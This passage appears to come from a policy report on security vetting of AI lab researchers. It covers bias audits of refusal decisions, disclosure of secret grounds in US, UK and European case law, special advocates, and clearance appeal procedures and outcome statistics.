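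A higher reversal rate in group B suggests that the lab refused people in that group on weaker evidence. Economists call comparing reversal rates in this way an outcome test. The test can mislead when the groups have different mixes of strong and weak cases, even if the lab treats similar cases the same way.

Suppose a lab refuses everyone who has either of two kinds of worrying file, regardless of group. Some files contain strong evidence, such as an undeclared payment from a foreign government, and reviewers uphold 80 per cent of these refusals. Others are ambiguous, such as those about a parent's job at a state-owned company, and reviewers uphold 40 per cent of these.

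| | Strong files | Ambiguous files | Refusals upheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 42 | 6 | 42 × 0.8 + 6 × 0.4 = 36 of 48 |
| Group B | 10 | 30 | 10 × 0.8 + 30 × 0.4 = 20 of 40 |

These are exactly the results in the audit, and the lab has applied one rule to everybody. Group B has more reversals because more of its members have parents who work abroad.

The test can also miss real bias. Suppose the lab refuses people in group A only on strong evidence, and reviewers uphold 80 per cent of those refusals. In group B, the lab refuses 32 people on even stronger evidence, and reviewers uphold 90 per cent of those refusals. It also refuses eight people in group B on ambiguous evidence, and reviewers uphold 40 per cent of those. Reviewers would uphold 32 of the 40 refusals in group B, or 80 per cent, the same rate as in group A, even though the lab refused eight people on evidence that would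 not have led it to refuse someone in group A.

The auditor has to read approved files as well as refused ones. If 60 people in group A kept their access despite ambiguous files, while everyone in group B with an ambiguous file lost it, the lab applied a stricter standard to group B. Whoever sorts the files into strong and ambiguous should not know which group each person belongs to.

Reviewers who follow the same guidelines as the lab will uphold a refusal that fits them, even if the rule behind it is unreasonable. A parent's job at a state-owned company, for example, may reveal almost nothing about whether an engineer is a security risk. No single lab has enough known spies to test this, so it would take a study of past cases across many employers, with a comparison group of honest staff who had similar relatives.

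### Running the audit when the grounds are secret

If the government keeps the evidence and sends the lab only a recommendation, neither the government nor the lab can do this audit alone. The lab knows its staff and what it did with each recommendation, but the agency knows the grounds for it. An outside statistician could compare refusal rates from the lab's records, but could not sort the files or judge which refusals were mistakes.

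The agency's inspector general would be a good choice to check for bias, because inspectors general can read classified files and have some independence from the officials who wrote them. GAO could do it at the request of Congress if the agency gave it access. The U.S. Code already requires ODNI's civil liberties office to report annually to the congressional intelligence committees on how intelligence policies directed at China affect the privacy and civil rights of Americans of Chinese descent. Congress could add vetting recommendations to that report, but would need to extend it beyond Americans to cover foreign researchers.

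The lab would give the auditor each person's group and the access decision, and the agency would open its files. The auditor would match the two sets of records, remove names and ask cleared reviewers to decide a sample of the cases again. Only the totals would need to become public. The British government withholds even refusal totals by country for its academic approval scheme, on national security grounds. Totals for broad groups, combined across several labs, would reveal less about which countries worry an agency. Combining labs would also solve the problem that one lab's most sensitive grade may contain only a few dozen people, too few for a reliable comparison.

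A lab that receives only recommendations can still keep a useful record. For each person it should note:

- the post, its sensitivity grade and why the lab asked for a check;
- the person's national origin and race, if they volunteer them, in a file that the people making the decision can't open;
- the lab's own provisional decision, written before it reads the recommendation;
- the recommendation, the number of days it took and any grounds or conditions the agency gave;
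- what the lab then did, including partial restrictions, and whether it told the person;
- any later change, and what prompted it.

The lab should also keep the same details for people it never sent to the agency. Otherwise it could repeat the Commerce unit's mistake by referring mostly staff with Chinese names and then finding that most of the warnings concern those staff.

The provisional decision is the most valuable entry because it shows the lab where the agency changed the result. Suppose the agency warned against 30 people whom the lab had been ready to accept, and 25 of them belonged to group B, although group B made up only a fifth of the people referred. The lab would not know whether the agency had good reasons, but it could send those 25 cases to the inspector general, who could read the grounds for each warning and find out.

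## Telling the person the case against them

An inspector general who reads the grounds for a warning still sees only the agency's side, so the other side has to come from the person concerned. In *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), the US Supreme Court considered the case of William Greene, who had tried to give his side without knowing who had spoken against him. Greene was an aeronautical engineer and the general manager of ERCO, a private company that built flight simulators and rocket launchers for the Navy.

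A military board withdrew Greene's clearance in December 1951. Before his appeal he learned the grounds, which were that between 1943 and 1947 he had associated with Communists, met Russian embassy officials and attended a dinner given by an alleged Communist front. Because he knew the grounds, he could answer them. He explained that the suspected Communists were friends of his former wife, and that disagreements over her views had helped end the marriage. He had gone to the embassy to sell ERCO's products, and the company's executives confirmed this. In January 1952 a review board restored his access to secret work.

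Fifteen months later the Secretary of the Navy overruled that decision without a hearing. ERCO dismissed Greene because it had no work for a general manager who could not enter its plant. His salary fell from $18,000 to $4,700 as an architectural draftsman. At a second hearing, in 1954, a new board pressed him about reports that he had shared his former wife's opinions. He denied it but could not find out who had made the claim. Members of such boards didn't know either. They normally worked from an investigator's summary and met neither the informant nor the investigator. The board decided against Greene, partly because it doubted that he was telling the truth.

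The Supreme Court ruled in his favour. Chief Justice Earl Warren wrote that when the government seriously harms someone on the basis of findings of fact, it must disclose its evidence so that the person has a chance to show it is untrue. He thought disclosure mattered most when the evidence came from witnesses, who may misremember, lie or bear a grudge. But the Court decided only that neither the president nor Congress had explicitly authorised the Defense Department to take away a man's job in this way. It left open whether the procedure would be constitutional if they did authorise it. Greene had to return to the Court in 1964 to establish his right to compensation for lost pay.

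Greene needed only to know the allegation to explain the embassy visits. To answer the claim that he had agreed with his wife, he also needed to know who the witnesses were and whether they disliked him, because the evidence was their memory of what he had said. A summary that leaves out the witnesses therefore helps a person answer some allegations more than others.

In 1961 the US Supreme Court limited the effect of Greene's victory. Rachel Brawner, a cook at a cafeteria inside a naval gun factory, had lost her entry badge for not meeting the security requirements, and nobody told her why she had failed them. The Court ruled five to four that the Navy owed her neither reasons nor a hearing. She had lost access to one workplace and could still cook elsewhere. A court might see an AI researcher whom the government kept out of a single lab as similar to Brawner, while one whom a clearance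 rule shut out of a whole field would look more like Greene.

### What American agencies must disclose

President Eisenhower supplied the missing authorisation eight months after the Greene ruling. The Office of the Federal Register's *Executive Order 10865* (1960) applies to people in industry who need access to classified information. Before a department finally refuses or withdraws access, it must normally give the person:

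- a written statement of reasons, "as comprehensive and detailed as the national security permits";
- time to reply in writing, and then a chance to appear in person with a lawyer;
- a chance to cross-examine people who made adverse statements about disputed facts;
- a final notice that shows which allegations the department upheld.

A statement of reasons usually groups the allegations by guideline. Under the guideline on foreign influence, for example, it might allege that the applicant has a brother who works for a provincial government in China, and that the applicant sent him $20,000. The applicant can admit having the brother, deny sending the money and produce bank records.

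Executive Order 10865 lets the department deciding on access use a statement from a secret informant whom the applicant cannot question, if the head of the department that supplied the statement certifies that revealing the informant's identity would substantially harm the national interest. The applicant must get a summary of the statement, and the decision-maker must allow for the lack of cross-examination. Only the head of the deciding department can refuse access in such a case, and only after personally reviewing it. This is a useful restraint, because an official who wants to rely on a secret informant has to persuade the head of the department to take responsibility for the refusal.

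President Clinton's Executive Order 12968 of 1995, reproduced by The American Presidency Project, sets the rules for government staff and applicants and leaves the 1960 procedure for contractors in place. Under the order, the agency must explain its decision in writing, in as much detail as national security permits. It must also supply the documents behind the decision within 30 days of a request, as far as the Freedom of Information Act or the Privacy Act would allow. Those laws have exemptions for classified information and confidential sources. The order does not provide for cross-examination.

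Few agencies send the documents without a request. ClearanceJobs names the NSA as one that does, and warns that people without a lawyer often fail to ask or make the request in the wrong form. Someone could therefore reply to a short statement of reasons without seeing the interview notes behind it.

Both orders let the government decide how much it can disclose without harming security. Under Executive Order 12968 of 1995, an agency's head or principal deputy can certify that a particular step in the procedure would damage national security by revealing classified information, and that certification is conclusive. Under either order, the head can bypass the whole procedure if it is inconsistent with national security. Executive Order 12968 also creates no right that a person could enforce in court. An agency that believed it could safely say no more could comply with that order by giving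 an applicant one vague sentence.

If an agency advised a lab to keep a researcher away from its model weights, neither order would help the researcher, because the weights are usually unclassified. The notice rules for consumer reports probably wouldn't apply either.

### A closed hearing in Britain

British tribunals use two devices to help a person answer secret evidence. A gist summarizes the evidence so that the person can answer it without learning its source. A special advocate is a security-cleared lawyer who sees the secret evidence and argues for the person, but may not discuss it with them. The UK Supreme Court's *Home Office v Tariq* (2011) is the leading case on whether someone who has lost a clearance must at least receive a gist.

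Kashif Tariq was an immigration officer. In August 2006 police arrested his brother and cousin during an investigation into a plot to attack transatlantic flights. They released the brother without charge, but a court later convicted the cousin of conspiracy to murder. Inquiries found nothing to suggest that Tariq had taken part. The Home Office still withdrew his clearance, and told him that his close association with suspects might lead them to pressure him to abuse his position. Tariq claimed that officials had discriminated against him by assuming that Muslims and people of Pakistani origin were easy to influence.

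The Home Office asked the employment tribunal to hear part of its defence in secret. A hearing of this kind runs as follows.

1. The special advocate meets the person and learns their side of the story.
2. The government gives the special advocate the secret material. From then on, the advocate needs the tribunal's permission to discuss it with the person, and the minister can object.
3. The special advocate argues that some of the material is harmless and that the person should see it, or at least a gist.
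4. The person and their own lawyers leave the room. The special advocate questions the government's witnesses and argues the case.
5. The tribunal gives its judgment, and may keep some of its reasons secret.

All nine Supreme Court judges agreed that the tribunal could use this procedure, but they disagreed about whether Tariq had to receive a gist detailed enough for him to give his lawyers effective instructions. The lower courts had ruled that he did, relying on *A v United Kingdom* (2009), a European Court of Human Rights case about foreign terrorism suspects whom Britain had detained without trial. The European Court gave the example of a man accused of attending a training camp at a stated place between stated dates. He can offer an alibi without knowing who reported him, but he could not effectively answer a general assertion that he is an extremist.

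The Supreme Court ruled by eight to one that Tariq had no absolute right to a gist of the secret case against him, though the tribunal could still order one if it thought it necessary. Lord Mance distinguished people whom the state locks up from someone who sues it for compensation. If the Home Office had to choose between revealing secrets and losing, it would have to pay claims that it could have defeated. Lord Mance also noted that Tariq knew the general case and could describe his dealings with his relatives. Lord Hope added that Tariq was "a volunteer, not a conscript", since he had chosen a job that required clearance.

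Lord Brown gave the best illustration of the government's difficulty. In his example, a relative secretly tells officials that an employee sees terrorism suspects more often than he admits. If officials describe the inconsistency in detail, the employee may work out which relative spoke to them, and that relative could be in danger. Officials can safely tell him only that they are not satisfied with his assurances, and he can do little but repeat those assurances.

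Lord Kerr dissented. The dispute was about whether Tariq was vulnerable to pressure, and Tariq himself was the critical source of evidence on that. If Tariq had to guess what the Home Office believed, the tribunal would lose the information it most needed. Lord Kerr accepted that some evidence is too sensitive to disclose even in summary, but he would then have stopped the trial, because he thought it better to hear neither side than only one.

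The government's conduct supported his suspicion that officials keep too much secret. The minister, or an official acting for him, had a paragraph removed from the tribunal's reasons for sitting in private. The paragraph summarised an argument the Home Office had made in front of Tariq's own representative. Tariq received the full text two months later. The European Court of Human Rights' *Gulamhussein and Tariq v. the United Kingdom* (2018) records that after the Supreme Court's ruling, more evidence came into the open part of the case, including documents with the full reasons for withdrawing his clearance. So the Home Office could disclose more than it had at first. The tribunal still unanimously rejected Tariq's claims in 2014.

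Lord Mance's argument about money doesn't fully apply to the original vetting decision. If vetters are barred from using evidence they cannot disclose, they may give a dangerous person access, which is worse than an undeserved payment. The Home Office reduced that danger by suspending Tariq on basic pay while it considered his case.

Bilal Gulamhussein, the other man in the 2018 case, was an administrative assistant in the immigration service. The Home Office told him that he associated with people suspected of supporting terrorism overseas, particularly the insurgency in Iraq. This was harder to answer than the case against Tariq, who could at least talk about a named brother and cousin, because Gulamhussein would have had to go through everyone he knew. He learned nothing more at the open hearing of his appeal, and the panel then upheld the refusal after considering the secret evidence.

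### Why European courts set different minimums

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *ZZ v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2013) set a firmer minimum for disclosure than *Tariq*. ZZ, a French and Algerian citizen, had lived in Britain for 15 years with his British wife, and they had eight children. In 2006 the government refused to let him back in. A special court for immigration and security cases found that he had been involved with an Algerian armed group in the 1990s, but gave its main reasons only in a secret judgment. The court acknowledged that ZZ had learned little of the case against him, and nothing about the critical issues.

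ZZ knew about several of the government's allegations, which concerned stays in Italy and Belgium, contact with certain people and large sums of money. The special court found his explanations and evidence on these points credible to a certain extent. It may have been right to reject his denials on the secret points, but he had no comparable chance to answer those.

Judging the Charter quotes the EU court's ruling that ZZ had to be told the essence of the grounds "in any event". The evidence behind them could stay secret if disclosing it would endanger state security. When the case returned to London, the Court of Appeal held that the need to protect evidence could affect how the government told him the essence but could not justify withholding it, according to WLR Daily's *ZZ (France) v Secretary of State for the Home Department (No 2)* (2014).

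Four years later the European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the EU, accepted less disclosure in *Regner v. Czech Republic* (2017). The Czech security authority had withdrawn the clearance of Václav Regner, a senior defence ministry official, because of an intelligence file. Its decision referred to the file but didn't disclose what it contained. Regner had no special advocate. The Czech judges read the whole file and, according to the Human Rights Law Centre, considered that this made up for his not being able to see it.

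The European judges agreed by ten votes to seven. They noted that Regner was later prosecuted over the ministry's contracts, and that warning him early could have hindered the investigation. They also wrote that it would have been desirable for the Czech authorities to give him at least a summary of the accusations, as far as secrecy allowed. There was a sound reason for the secrecy at the start, but Regner still had no summary when his court cases ended.

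| Case | What the person stood to lose | Who could see the secret evidence on their side or as a check | Minimum the person had to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A v United Kingdom* | Liberty | Special advocate and judges | Enough to give effective instructions |
| *ZZ* | Entry to the country where his family lived | Special advocates and judges | The essence of the grounds |
| *Tariq* | Compensation for discrimination | Special advocate and tribunal | No fixed minimum beyond the general case he already knew |
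| *Regner* | A clearance and a government post | Judges | No fixed minimum |

The difference is partly due to the stakes and partly to the laws that the courts were applying. EU law gives citizens of member states a right to move between them, and a directive entitles anyone whom a state excludes on security grounds to learn why, with an exception for state security. The EU court would not let that exception eliminate the person's right to answer the case against them. The European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a fair hearing but doesn't list what the person must be told, so the judges in *Regner* looked at the procedure as a whole and accepted that a judge's thorough review could make up for reasons the person was not given.

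The European Court of Human Rights has long been lenient with governments over vetting. In 1987 it accepted Sweden's refusal to employ a technician at a naval museum on the basis of a police file he could not see. In 2018 it rejected the complaints of Tariq and Gulamhussein as inadmissible, and Graham (2018) read the decision as approval of the British approach. In England, the Court of Appeal had already refused in 2015 to extend *ZZ* to Mr Kiani, another immigration officer who had lost his clearance.

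The European Court of Human Rights' leniency has limits. In *Aydoğan and Dara Radyo Televizyon Yayıncılık Anonim Şirketi v. Turkey* (February 2018), it found that Turkey had violated freedom of expression by refusing a broadcaster security clearance. The court objected to the combination of undisclosed grounds and inadequate review. In *Muhammad and Muhammad v. Romania* (2020), it ruled for two Pakistani students whom Romania had expelled as security threats. The students had learned which legal provisions applied but not what they had supposedly done. Romania's intelligence service then published details of the accusations in a press release, which made it hard to argue that the students could not have been told them.

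The 2022 EU ruling in *GM* comes closest to the proposals for AI labs. Hungary had withdrawn a Syrian man's refugee status after two security agencies declared him a danger without giving the asylum office their reasons. The EU court ruled that he was entitled to know the essence of the grounds against him, and that the law could not oblige the asylum office to follow an unexplained opinion, because the office had to assess the facts for itself. *GM* concerned asylum law and does not bind an American employer, but a lab that receives only a recommendation is in the same position as the asylum office.

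### The no-fly list

American courts have forced the government to say more about its no-fly list, which names people barred from boarding aircraft. Previously, someone an airline had turned away could send an inquiry to the Department of Homeland Security, but the reply would neither confirm nor deny that they were on the list. Thirteen US citizens and permanent residents challenged this in *Latif v. Holder*.

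In June 2014 Judge Anna Brown, of the federal court in Oregon, ruled that the process was unconstitutional. She ordered the government to tell the plaintiffs whether they were on the list and to give those who were on it enough of the reasons to respond. Where the full reasons were secret, she suggested unclassified summaries or disclosure to lawyers with clearances. That October the government told seven of the thirteen plaintiffs that they were not on the list. It had apparently treated this as secret until the judge's order, which left the seven unable to plan a flight with any confidence.

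The government changed its procedure in 2015. Americans on the list can now learn that they are on it and ask for more information. They may then get an unclassified summary and reply to it, but the government can shorten or withhold the summary if it thinks security requires it.

Four of the remaining plaintiffs argued that their summaries were not enough. They wanted all the reasons, the underlying evidence and a hearing with witnesses. In *Kashem v. Barr* (2019), a federal appeals court ruled against them. It weighed their interest in travelling against the government's interest in security, and concluded that they had received enough to respond. The court ruled only on what these four had received, so the case doesn't establish that an empty summary would be lawful.

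Together, the two cases suggest that refusing to confirm or explain anything is hard to defend, but that judges will accept a fairly thin summary. They also weaken the claim that notice is impossible. The no-fly list draws on some of the government's most sensitive intelligence, and it has kept operating since the government began telling people they are on it.

### What a special advocate can do without instructions

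If a gist gives too little detail, a special advocate may be the only person who can test the evidence on the person's behalf. The British judge Lord Justice Sedley wrote that the special advocate "represents no-one", but considered the system the best way yet devised to make a trial without disclosure less harsh. Advocates are most useful when they can find faults in the government's papers, such as a supposed secret that is already public, two reports that come from the same informant, or an impossible date. Lord Mance and Lord Kerr thought the special advocate had probably obtained the release of the tribunal's reasons in Tariq's case.

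Advocates can do much less about facts that only the person knows. Suppose the secret file places an engineer at a meeting in Vienna on 3 May. If she told the advocate beforehand that she spent that week in hospital in Leeds, the advocate can produce the records. If she didn't mention it, the advocate cannot ask her. She would have to describe years of travel, friendships and payments in advance, in the hope of covering whatever the file alleges.

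In the immigration court that heard ZZ's case, the person can still write to the special advocate through a lawyer after the advocate has seen the secret file. The advocate can only acknowledge receipt unless the court permits a fuller reply.

Special advocates have criticised this. Four gave evidence to a parliamentary committee, which in 2007 reported concern about the ban on communication and about cases in which the person received no gist. When the government proposed in 2011 to extend closed hearings to ordinary civil claims, 57 special advocates signed a response that called such hearings inherently unfair. They wrote that they rarely asked for permission to speak to the person, because a request was unlikely to succeed and could reveal their thinking to the government's lawyers. They also said that they had no practical way to call their own evidence and often faced second-hand or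 third-hand reports.

The government replied that special advocates protected people effectively, and offered the advocates more training and support. It had accepted in 2005 that they could in principle call expert witnesses, but according to a later official guide, none had yet called any witness. It would not let them communicate freely with those people, because even an innocent-looking question might reveal a secret. Parliament extended closed hearings in 2013. Sir Duncan Ouseley, a retired judge who reviewed those hearings for the government in 2022, recommended better support for special advocates but did not recommend abolishing the system.

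The government's worry about questions is reasonable. If the advocate asks the engineer where she was on 3 May, the engineer learns which date interests the agency. But a judge could approve a broader question, such as asking for her travel records for the whole year. An agency that advises AI labs could use the same method before it makes any recommendation, by asking everyone with access to model weights for the same records.

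### One allegation at four levels of detail

An invented case shows how much depends on the wording. An intelligence agency's source dines with an officer of a foreign intelligence service, who says that an AI researcher gave him a USB stick of secret training code at a conference. In fact the officer is the researcher's old classmate, and the researcher gave him only the slides from a public talk, not knowing whom he works for. The officer exaggerated his success to impress his colleagues.

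| Level | What the researcher reads | What the researcher can rebut | What it reveals about the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare conclusion | "We cannot approve your access for security reasons." | Nothing specific. The researcher can offer only good references. | Nothing |
| General ground | "You have passed sensitive information to a foreign government." | The researcher can deny it and list foreign contacts, but has no reason to mention the slides. | The agency has some information about a leak. |
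| Gist | "At a conference in Singapore in March 2025, you gave a USB stick containing your employer's code to a person linked to a foreign intelligence service." | The researcher can name the classmate, produce the slides and ask the lab to check its download records. | Someone saw the handover, or the classmate talked about it. |
| Full report | "On 15 March the officer told our source over dinner that you had given him the code the night before." | The researcher can also argue that the officer had a motive to boast and that the source never saw the stick. | The identity of the source, to anyone who knows who was at dinner |

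Most of the benefit to an innocent researcher comes at the third level. The gist describes the researcher's own conduct, with a place and a month, and leaves out who reported it. It also lets the lab help, because the lab's records could show whether the researcher had copied any code before the trip. A lab that had received only a bare warning would not know what to look for.

Seeing the full report would also let the person make the argument about boasting, which could be decisive if the slides have disappeared. Greene had the same need to test other people's accounts. But disclosing the report could get the source killed, and the agency can consider that argument without the person's help. An independent reviewer or special advocate with access to the report should check that the agency has done so.

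If the allegation is true, even the gist could expose the source. A guilty researcher could show it to the officer, who might remember telling only one person about the stick. The agency could blur the details, for example by replacing Singapore and March with "a conference abroad in 2025". But this hides nothing if the researcher went to only one such conference, and an honest researcher who went to ten may not remember the right one.

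There are better ways to protect the source. The agency could look for the same fact somewhere less sensitive, such as the lab's own logs, and base the gist on that. Or the lab could ask everyone in the same sensitivity grade to declare any storage devices they had given to outsiders at conferences over the past two years. The researcher would probably mention the slides, without learning that anyone had made a report. Not mentioning them would be weak evidence of guilt, because people forget small favours.

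Sometimes the government cannot safely disclose even a gist of its case. After the British courts required gists for control orders, which restricted the movements of terrorism suspects, the government abandoned several orders instead of disclosing its case. Congress could give an agency that advises labs a similar choice by barring it from using an allegation in a recommendation unless it gives the researcher the gist. The agency would then sometimes have to stay silent about a real spy. A narrower rule would let it warn the lab without giving the researcher a gist, but the warning would last only for a fixed period and would require the personal approval of the agency's head and a review by someone who can read the full report. During that time the lab could keep the researcher employed but away from model weights, and the agency could look for evidence it could disclose.

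## Hearings and appeals, and how often they overturn a refusal

Receiving a gist, or even a full statement of reasons, helps only if the person can reply to someone with the power to change the decision. The most developed US procedure for this is at the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals (DOHA), the Pentagon office whose published rulings Miller counted by country. DOHA hears disputed clearance cases involving employees of defence contractors and, by its own account, of contractors to more than 30 other federal departments and agencies. If an AI lab took on classified work, its employees' disputes would probably go to DOHA too.

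### A contractor's case at DOHA

Suppose an engineer at a company with a defence contract applies for a clearance, and something in her file worries DCSA, the agency that investigates and adjudicates these cases. *DOHA Hearings*, a July 2026 guide by Jones, sets out the steps and deadlines that follow.

1. Statement of reasons. DCSA sends the engineer its allegations.
2. Reply. She has 20 days from receipt to answer under oath, admitting or denying each allegation, and she must ask for a hearing in the same document. A general denial doesn't count. If she misses the deadline, DOHA can stop processing her case.
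3. Withdrawal or a decision on paper. If her answer shows that the allegations are unfounded, the government's lawyer can withdraw them. If the dispute continues but neither side wants a hearing, she receives the government's file and has 30 days to add evidence before an administrative judge decides.
4. Hearing. This usually takes place on Microsoft Teams. Both sides can question witnesses, and the judge then writes a decision.
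5. Appeal. Either side can go to the three-member Appeal Board. The notice of appeal is due 15 days after the date printed on the judge's decision, and the written argument 45 days after it.

At the hearing, the government must support the allegations the engineer disputes with "substantial evidence", a lower standard than showing that they are probably true. She must then rebut them or show why they don't make her a risk. She carries the final burden of persuasion, and the guidelines tell the judge to resolve any doubt against her, so a judge who thinks she is probably trustworthy can still refuse her. When DOHA upholds a refusal, it has decided only that a doubt remains, not that the person is dangerous.

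The judge cannot issue subpoenas, so if the allegation concerns a payment from a university and the colleague who arranged it doesn't want to testify, the engineer has to make her case without his testimony. She can bring a lawyer at her own expense, or a friend or relative, but the government always has a lawyer at the hearing.

The Appeal Board accepts no new evidence and considers only whether the judge made a harmful error. Disagreeing with how the judge weighed the evidence is not enough. ClearanceJobs Blog's *Security Clearance Denial* describes applicants in early 2018 who told the board that they had dealt with their debts since the refusal, but this did not help them. So a letter from the university that arrives a week after the hearing record closes may be useless, however clearly it explains the payment. If she loses, she has to wait a year from the judge's decision, and then needs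 an employer to apply for her again.

#### Time and money

DOHA publishes no average time, but the waits in three recent cases were similar. Jones describes a software engineer who received a statement of reasons on 9 May 2025 and a refusal on 30 January 2026, 266 days later. Every DOHA judge was on furlough for 43 of those days because of a government shutdown. In DOHA's *Appeal Board Decision* (2025), an applicant without a lawyer waited 258 days for the judge's refusal and another 62 for the board's ruling. DOHA records that a third applicant also waited 258 days and won in December 2025, after which the government appealed. Three cases are too few to establish an average, but they suggest that an employer may have to keep a post open for eight or nine months.

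The cost depends mostly on the lawyer. DOHA never repays legal fees, even to someone who wins. A successful applicant can claim lost earnings only by showing, with clear and convincing evidence, that the Defense Department's gross negligence was the main cause. Applicants cannot claim compensation for lost job opportunities, so an innocent researcher who took a worse job while the case ran would bear the loss.

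### The hearings the Pentagon cancelled

Contractors have long had better appeal rights than the government's own staff. The DoD Inspector General's *DoD Security Clearance Adjudication and Appeal Process* (2003) traced this partly to a 1994 report in which the department told Congress that trial-type hearings for its staff would cost too much and take too long. The department also assumed that a civil servant who lost a clearance could often move to another post, while a contractor's employee would lose the job. By 2003 cuts had removed many of those other posts, and the inspector general no longer found the distinction convincing. An AI lab with plenty of less sensitive research could soften a mistaken refusal of access to model weights by moving the person to that work. It would lose this option if it put most of its research staff in the top grade.

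In October 2024 the Pentagon adopted a plan for DCSA to hold hearings for service members and civilian staff. *Legal Determination* (2026), issued by the Department of War, as the Defense Department is now called, ended these hearings on 6 February 2026. Earl Matthews, the department's general counsel, pointed out that Executive Order 12968 entitles people to appear before an authority other than the one that investigated them. DCSA is the government's main investigator, so it could not hear challenges to its own work.

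Matthews also found that DCSA had failed to meet requirements on the right to a lawyer, on witnesses, and on giving people the evidence against them in time. He voided every decision based on DCSA's hearings and sent the cases to DOHA. People who lost may get a remedy if DOHA finds that DCSA denied them due process. DOHA can also order a new hearing for people who won if it thinks an error is reasonably likely to have harmed national security. Matthews did not say how many decisions he had voided.

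In a legal opinion of 11 May, Assistant Attorney General T. Elliot Gaiser extended the rule to Pentagon intelligence agencies that carry out extra investigations of their own staff. ClearanceJobs' *Pentagon Legal Opinion Ends DCSA Security Clearance Hearing Program* (2026) reports that Gaiser thought one purpose of the rule could be to give the person a reviewer who can look at the evidence afresh. That reasoning applies equally to an agency that warns an AI lab about a researcher. If the researcher complains, somebody outside the team that wrote the warning should read the file.

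DOHA is separate from DCSA but part of the Pentagon. Its judges are department lawyers appointed by the general counsel, and they lack the protected status of court judges. In 2003 one director supervised DOHA's judges, its Appeal Board and the lawyers who argued the government's side, although he did not involve himself in the merits of individual cases.

### Other places to appeal

The Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, has its own procedure under 10 CFR part 710. The person can ask a local manager to decide from the existing papers, normally within 15 days, or ask for a hearing before an administrative judge. ClearanceJobs' *Navigating DOE Security Clearance Appeals* (2025) recommends the hearing in most cases. The judges work for the department's Office of Hearings and Appeals and hear cases from both employees and contractors. In the 2023 financial year,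 they took about 10 days on average to decide after receiving the transcript, not counting the wait for the hearing (DOE Office of Hearings and Appeals, 2024). The losing side can appeal within the department.

Executive Order 12968 gives federal employees a written appeal to a panel of at least three people, two of them from outside the security field. Agencies have applied the order very differently. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2014) found that some parts of the Department of Homeland Security let employees question witnesses while others did not. Government employees got their hearing after the decision to revoke a clearance, when they might already be out of work, whereas contractors got theirs before it.

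At the Defense Department, a DOHA judge met the service member or civil servant and wrote a recommendation, and then a board that had not met them made the decision. Most boards kept the recommendation from the person. Army officials told GAO that people might mistake a favourable recommendation for the final result and be disappointed. That is a poor reason to withhold the view of the only official who heard them speak. The Army and Air Force boards also announced their decisions in short memos without explanation, so the person couldn't tell whether the board had considered their answer.

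GAO urged the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to consider whether agencies should follow a more uniform procedure. That review was still unfinished in October 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The Review ODNI Agreed to in 2014 Is Still Not Done* (2026).

DOHA can rule on a contractor's Top Secret clearance, but the agency that controls the most closely guarded intelligence decides separately whether the person may see it. An engineer can therefore win at DOHA and still be refused access to that intelligence.

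In Britain, the Security Vetting Appeals Panel hears cases from civil servants and contractors' staff who have lost a clearance and exhausted their own organisation's appeals. A senior or retired judge chairs it, and its members come from outside the department that made the decision. It can read secret evidence but only advises the head of the department. The panel upheld the refusal of clearance to Bilal Gulamhussein, the immigration assistant who could not find out which of his acquaintances worried the Home Office. People applying for a first job cannot use it, which would exclude most of the researchers an AI lab turns away. Staff of the intelligence services go to a separate tribunal.

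| Body | Independence | Can it use evidence the person has not seen? | Does its decision bind the agency? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOHA | Separate from the investigators, inside the Defense Department | Within limits, and then only the secretary can finally refuse | Yes, although the secretary can bypass the process for national security reasons |
| Energy Department judges | Separate from the security office, inside the department | Within similar limits for contractors | Yes, unless a further appeal changes it |
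| Panels for federal employees | Chosen by the agency's head, with a majority from outside security | Yes | Yes, unless the head decides personally |
| UK Security Vetting Appeals Panel | Outside the department | Yes | No |

The British panel is the most independent of these bodies but has the least power, since departments can reject its advice. Whether its independence or its lack of power matters more to the person appealing depends on how often departments reject that advice. There does not seem to be a regular public count of those rejections or of the appeals the panel upholds.

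### The outcome figures

A reversal rate is the share of appealed refusals that the appeal body overturns. Outsiders can calculate it for a two-level system only if the agency publishes the number of refusals, the number of appeals, and the results at each level. None of the American bodies below has published all three for any recent year.

| Body and period | Refusals or revocations | Appeals | Overturned at the first level | Overturned at the final level |
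|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy Department, 2023 | No figure | 144 cases received, 141 decided | No figure | No figure |
| Defense Department, 2021 | 1,810 | No figure | No figure | No figure |
| DOHA, early 2018 | No figure | 24 at the Appeal Board | No figure | 1, and 1 sent back |
| DOHA, part of 2017 | 486 | No figure | No figure | No figure |
| Homeland Security, 2013 | 113 | 24 at the final level | No figure | 1 |

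The Defense Department figure for 2021 comes from Jones, who warns in *Security Clearance Denial Rates* against drawing strong conclusions from it. It combines refusals and revocations, and the 836,461 cases behind it include checks unrelated to clearances. DCSA sent about 16,380 preliminary letters that year and about 1,744 final ones. The difference doesn't show how many people persuaded the agency not to refuse them, because DCSA did not explain the figures, and some people may have resigned, lost their sponsor or still been waiting at the end of the year.

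Older figures suggest that some people give up early. According to an undated ClearanceJobs article, 35,000 to 40,000 cases reached DOHA each year, and about 4 per cent led to a preliminary refusal. Roughly one in ten people who received a statement of reasons never replied.

DOHA publishes its judges' decisions individually, without totals, and the nearest substitute is Miller's count, which ends in 2016. In that count, even applicants with ties only to China won more than a third of their cases. In early 2018, one in 24 of the refusals before the Appeal Board became a clearance. The board's rate is lower, as one would expect, because it looks for mistakes by the judge, while the judge considers what the applicant has to say. The board's 4 per cent therefore badly understates the chances of an applicant who hasn't yet had a hearing.

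Homeland Security's final board also reinstated one person out of 24. Its records don't show how many people had already won at the first appeal. Officials there told GAO that many employees resign before a final decision, and the department did not count those cases as revocations. The Defense Department's records had a worse gap. It revoked the clearances of more than 16,000 service members and civilian staff between 2009 and 2013, but its main database showed fewer than 3,000 statements of reasons because staff had left the field blank.

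The Energy Department could most easily fill the gap in its figures on how often hearings overturn a refusal. Its hearings office marks each case as granted or denied in weekly online summaries, such as the DOE Office of Hearings and Appeals' *Summary of Decisions* (2025) for one week in December, so a reader could count the outcomes. The security section of the office's annual report for 2023 gives the number of decisions but not how many were granted or denied. The office had 96 cases in 2017, according to ClearanceJobs' *Department of Energy Security Clearance Denials and Appeals 2017 Stats* (2018), and its caseload has grown since.

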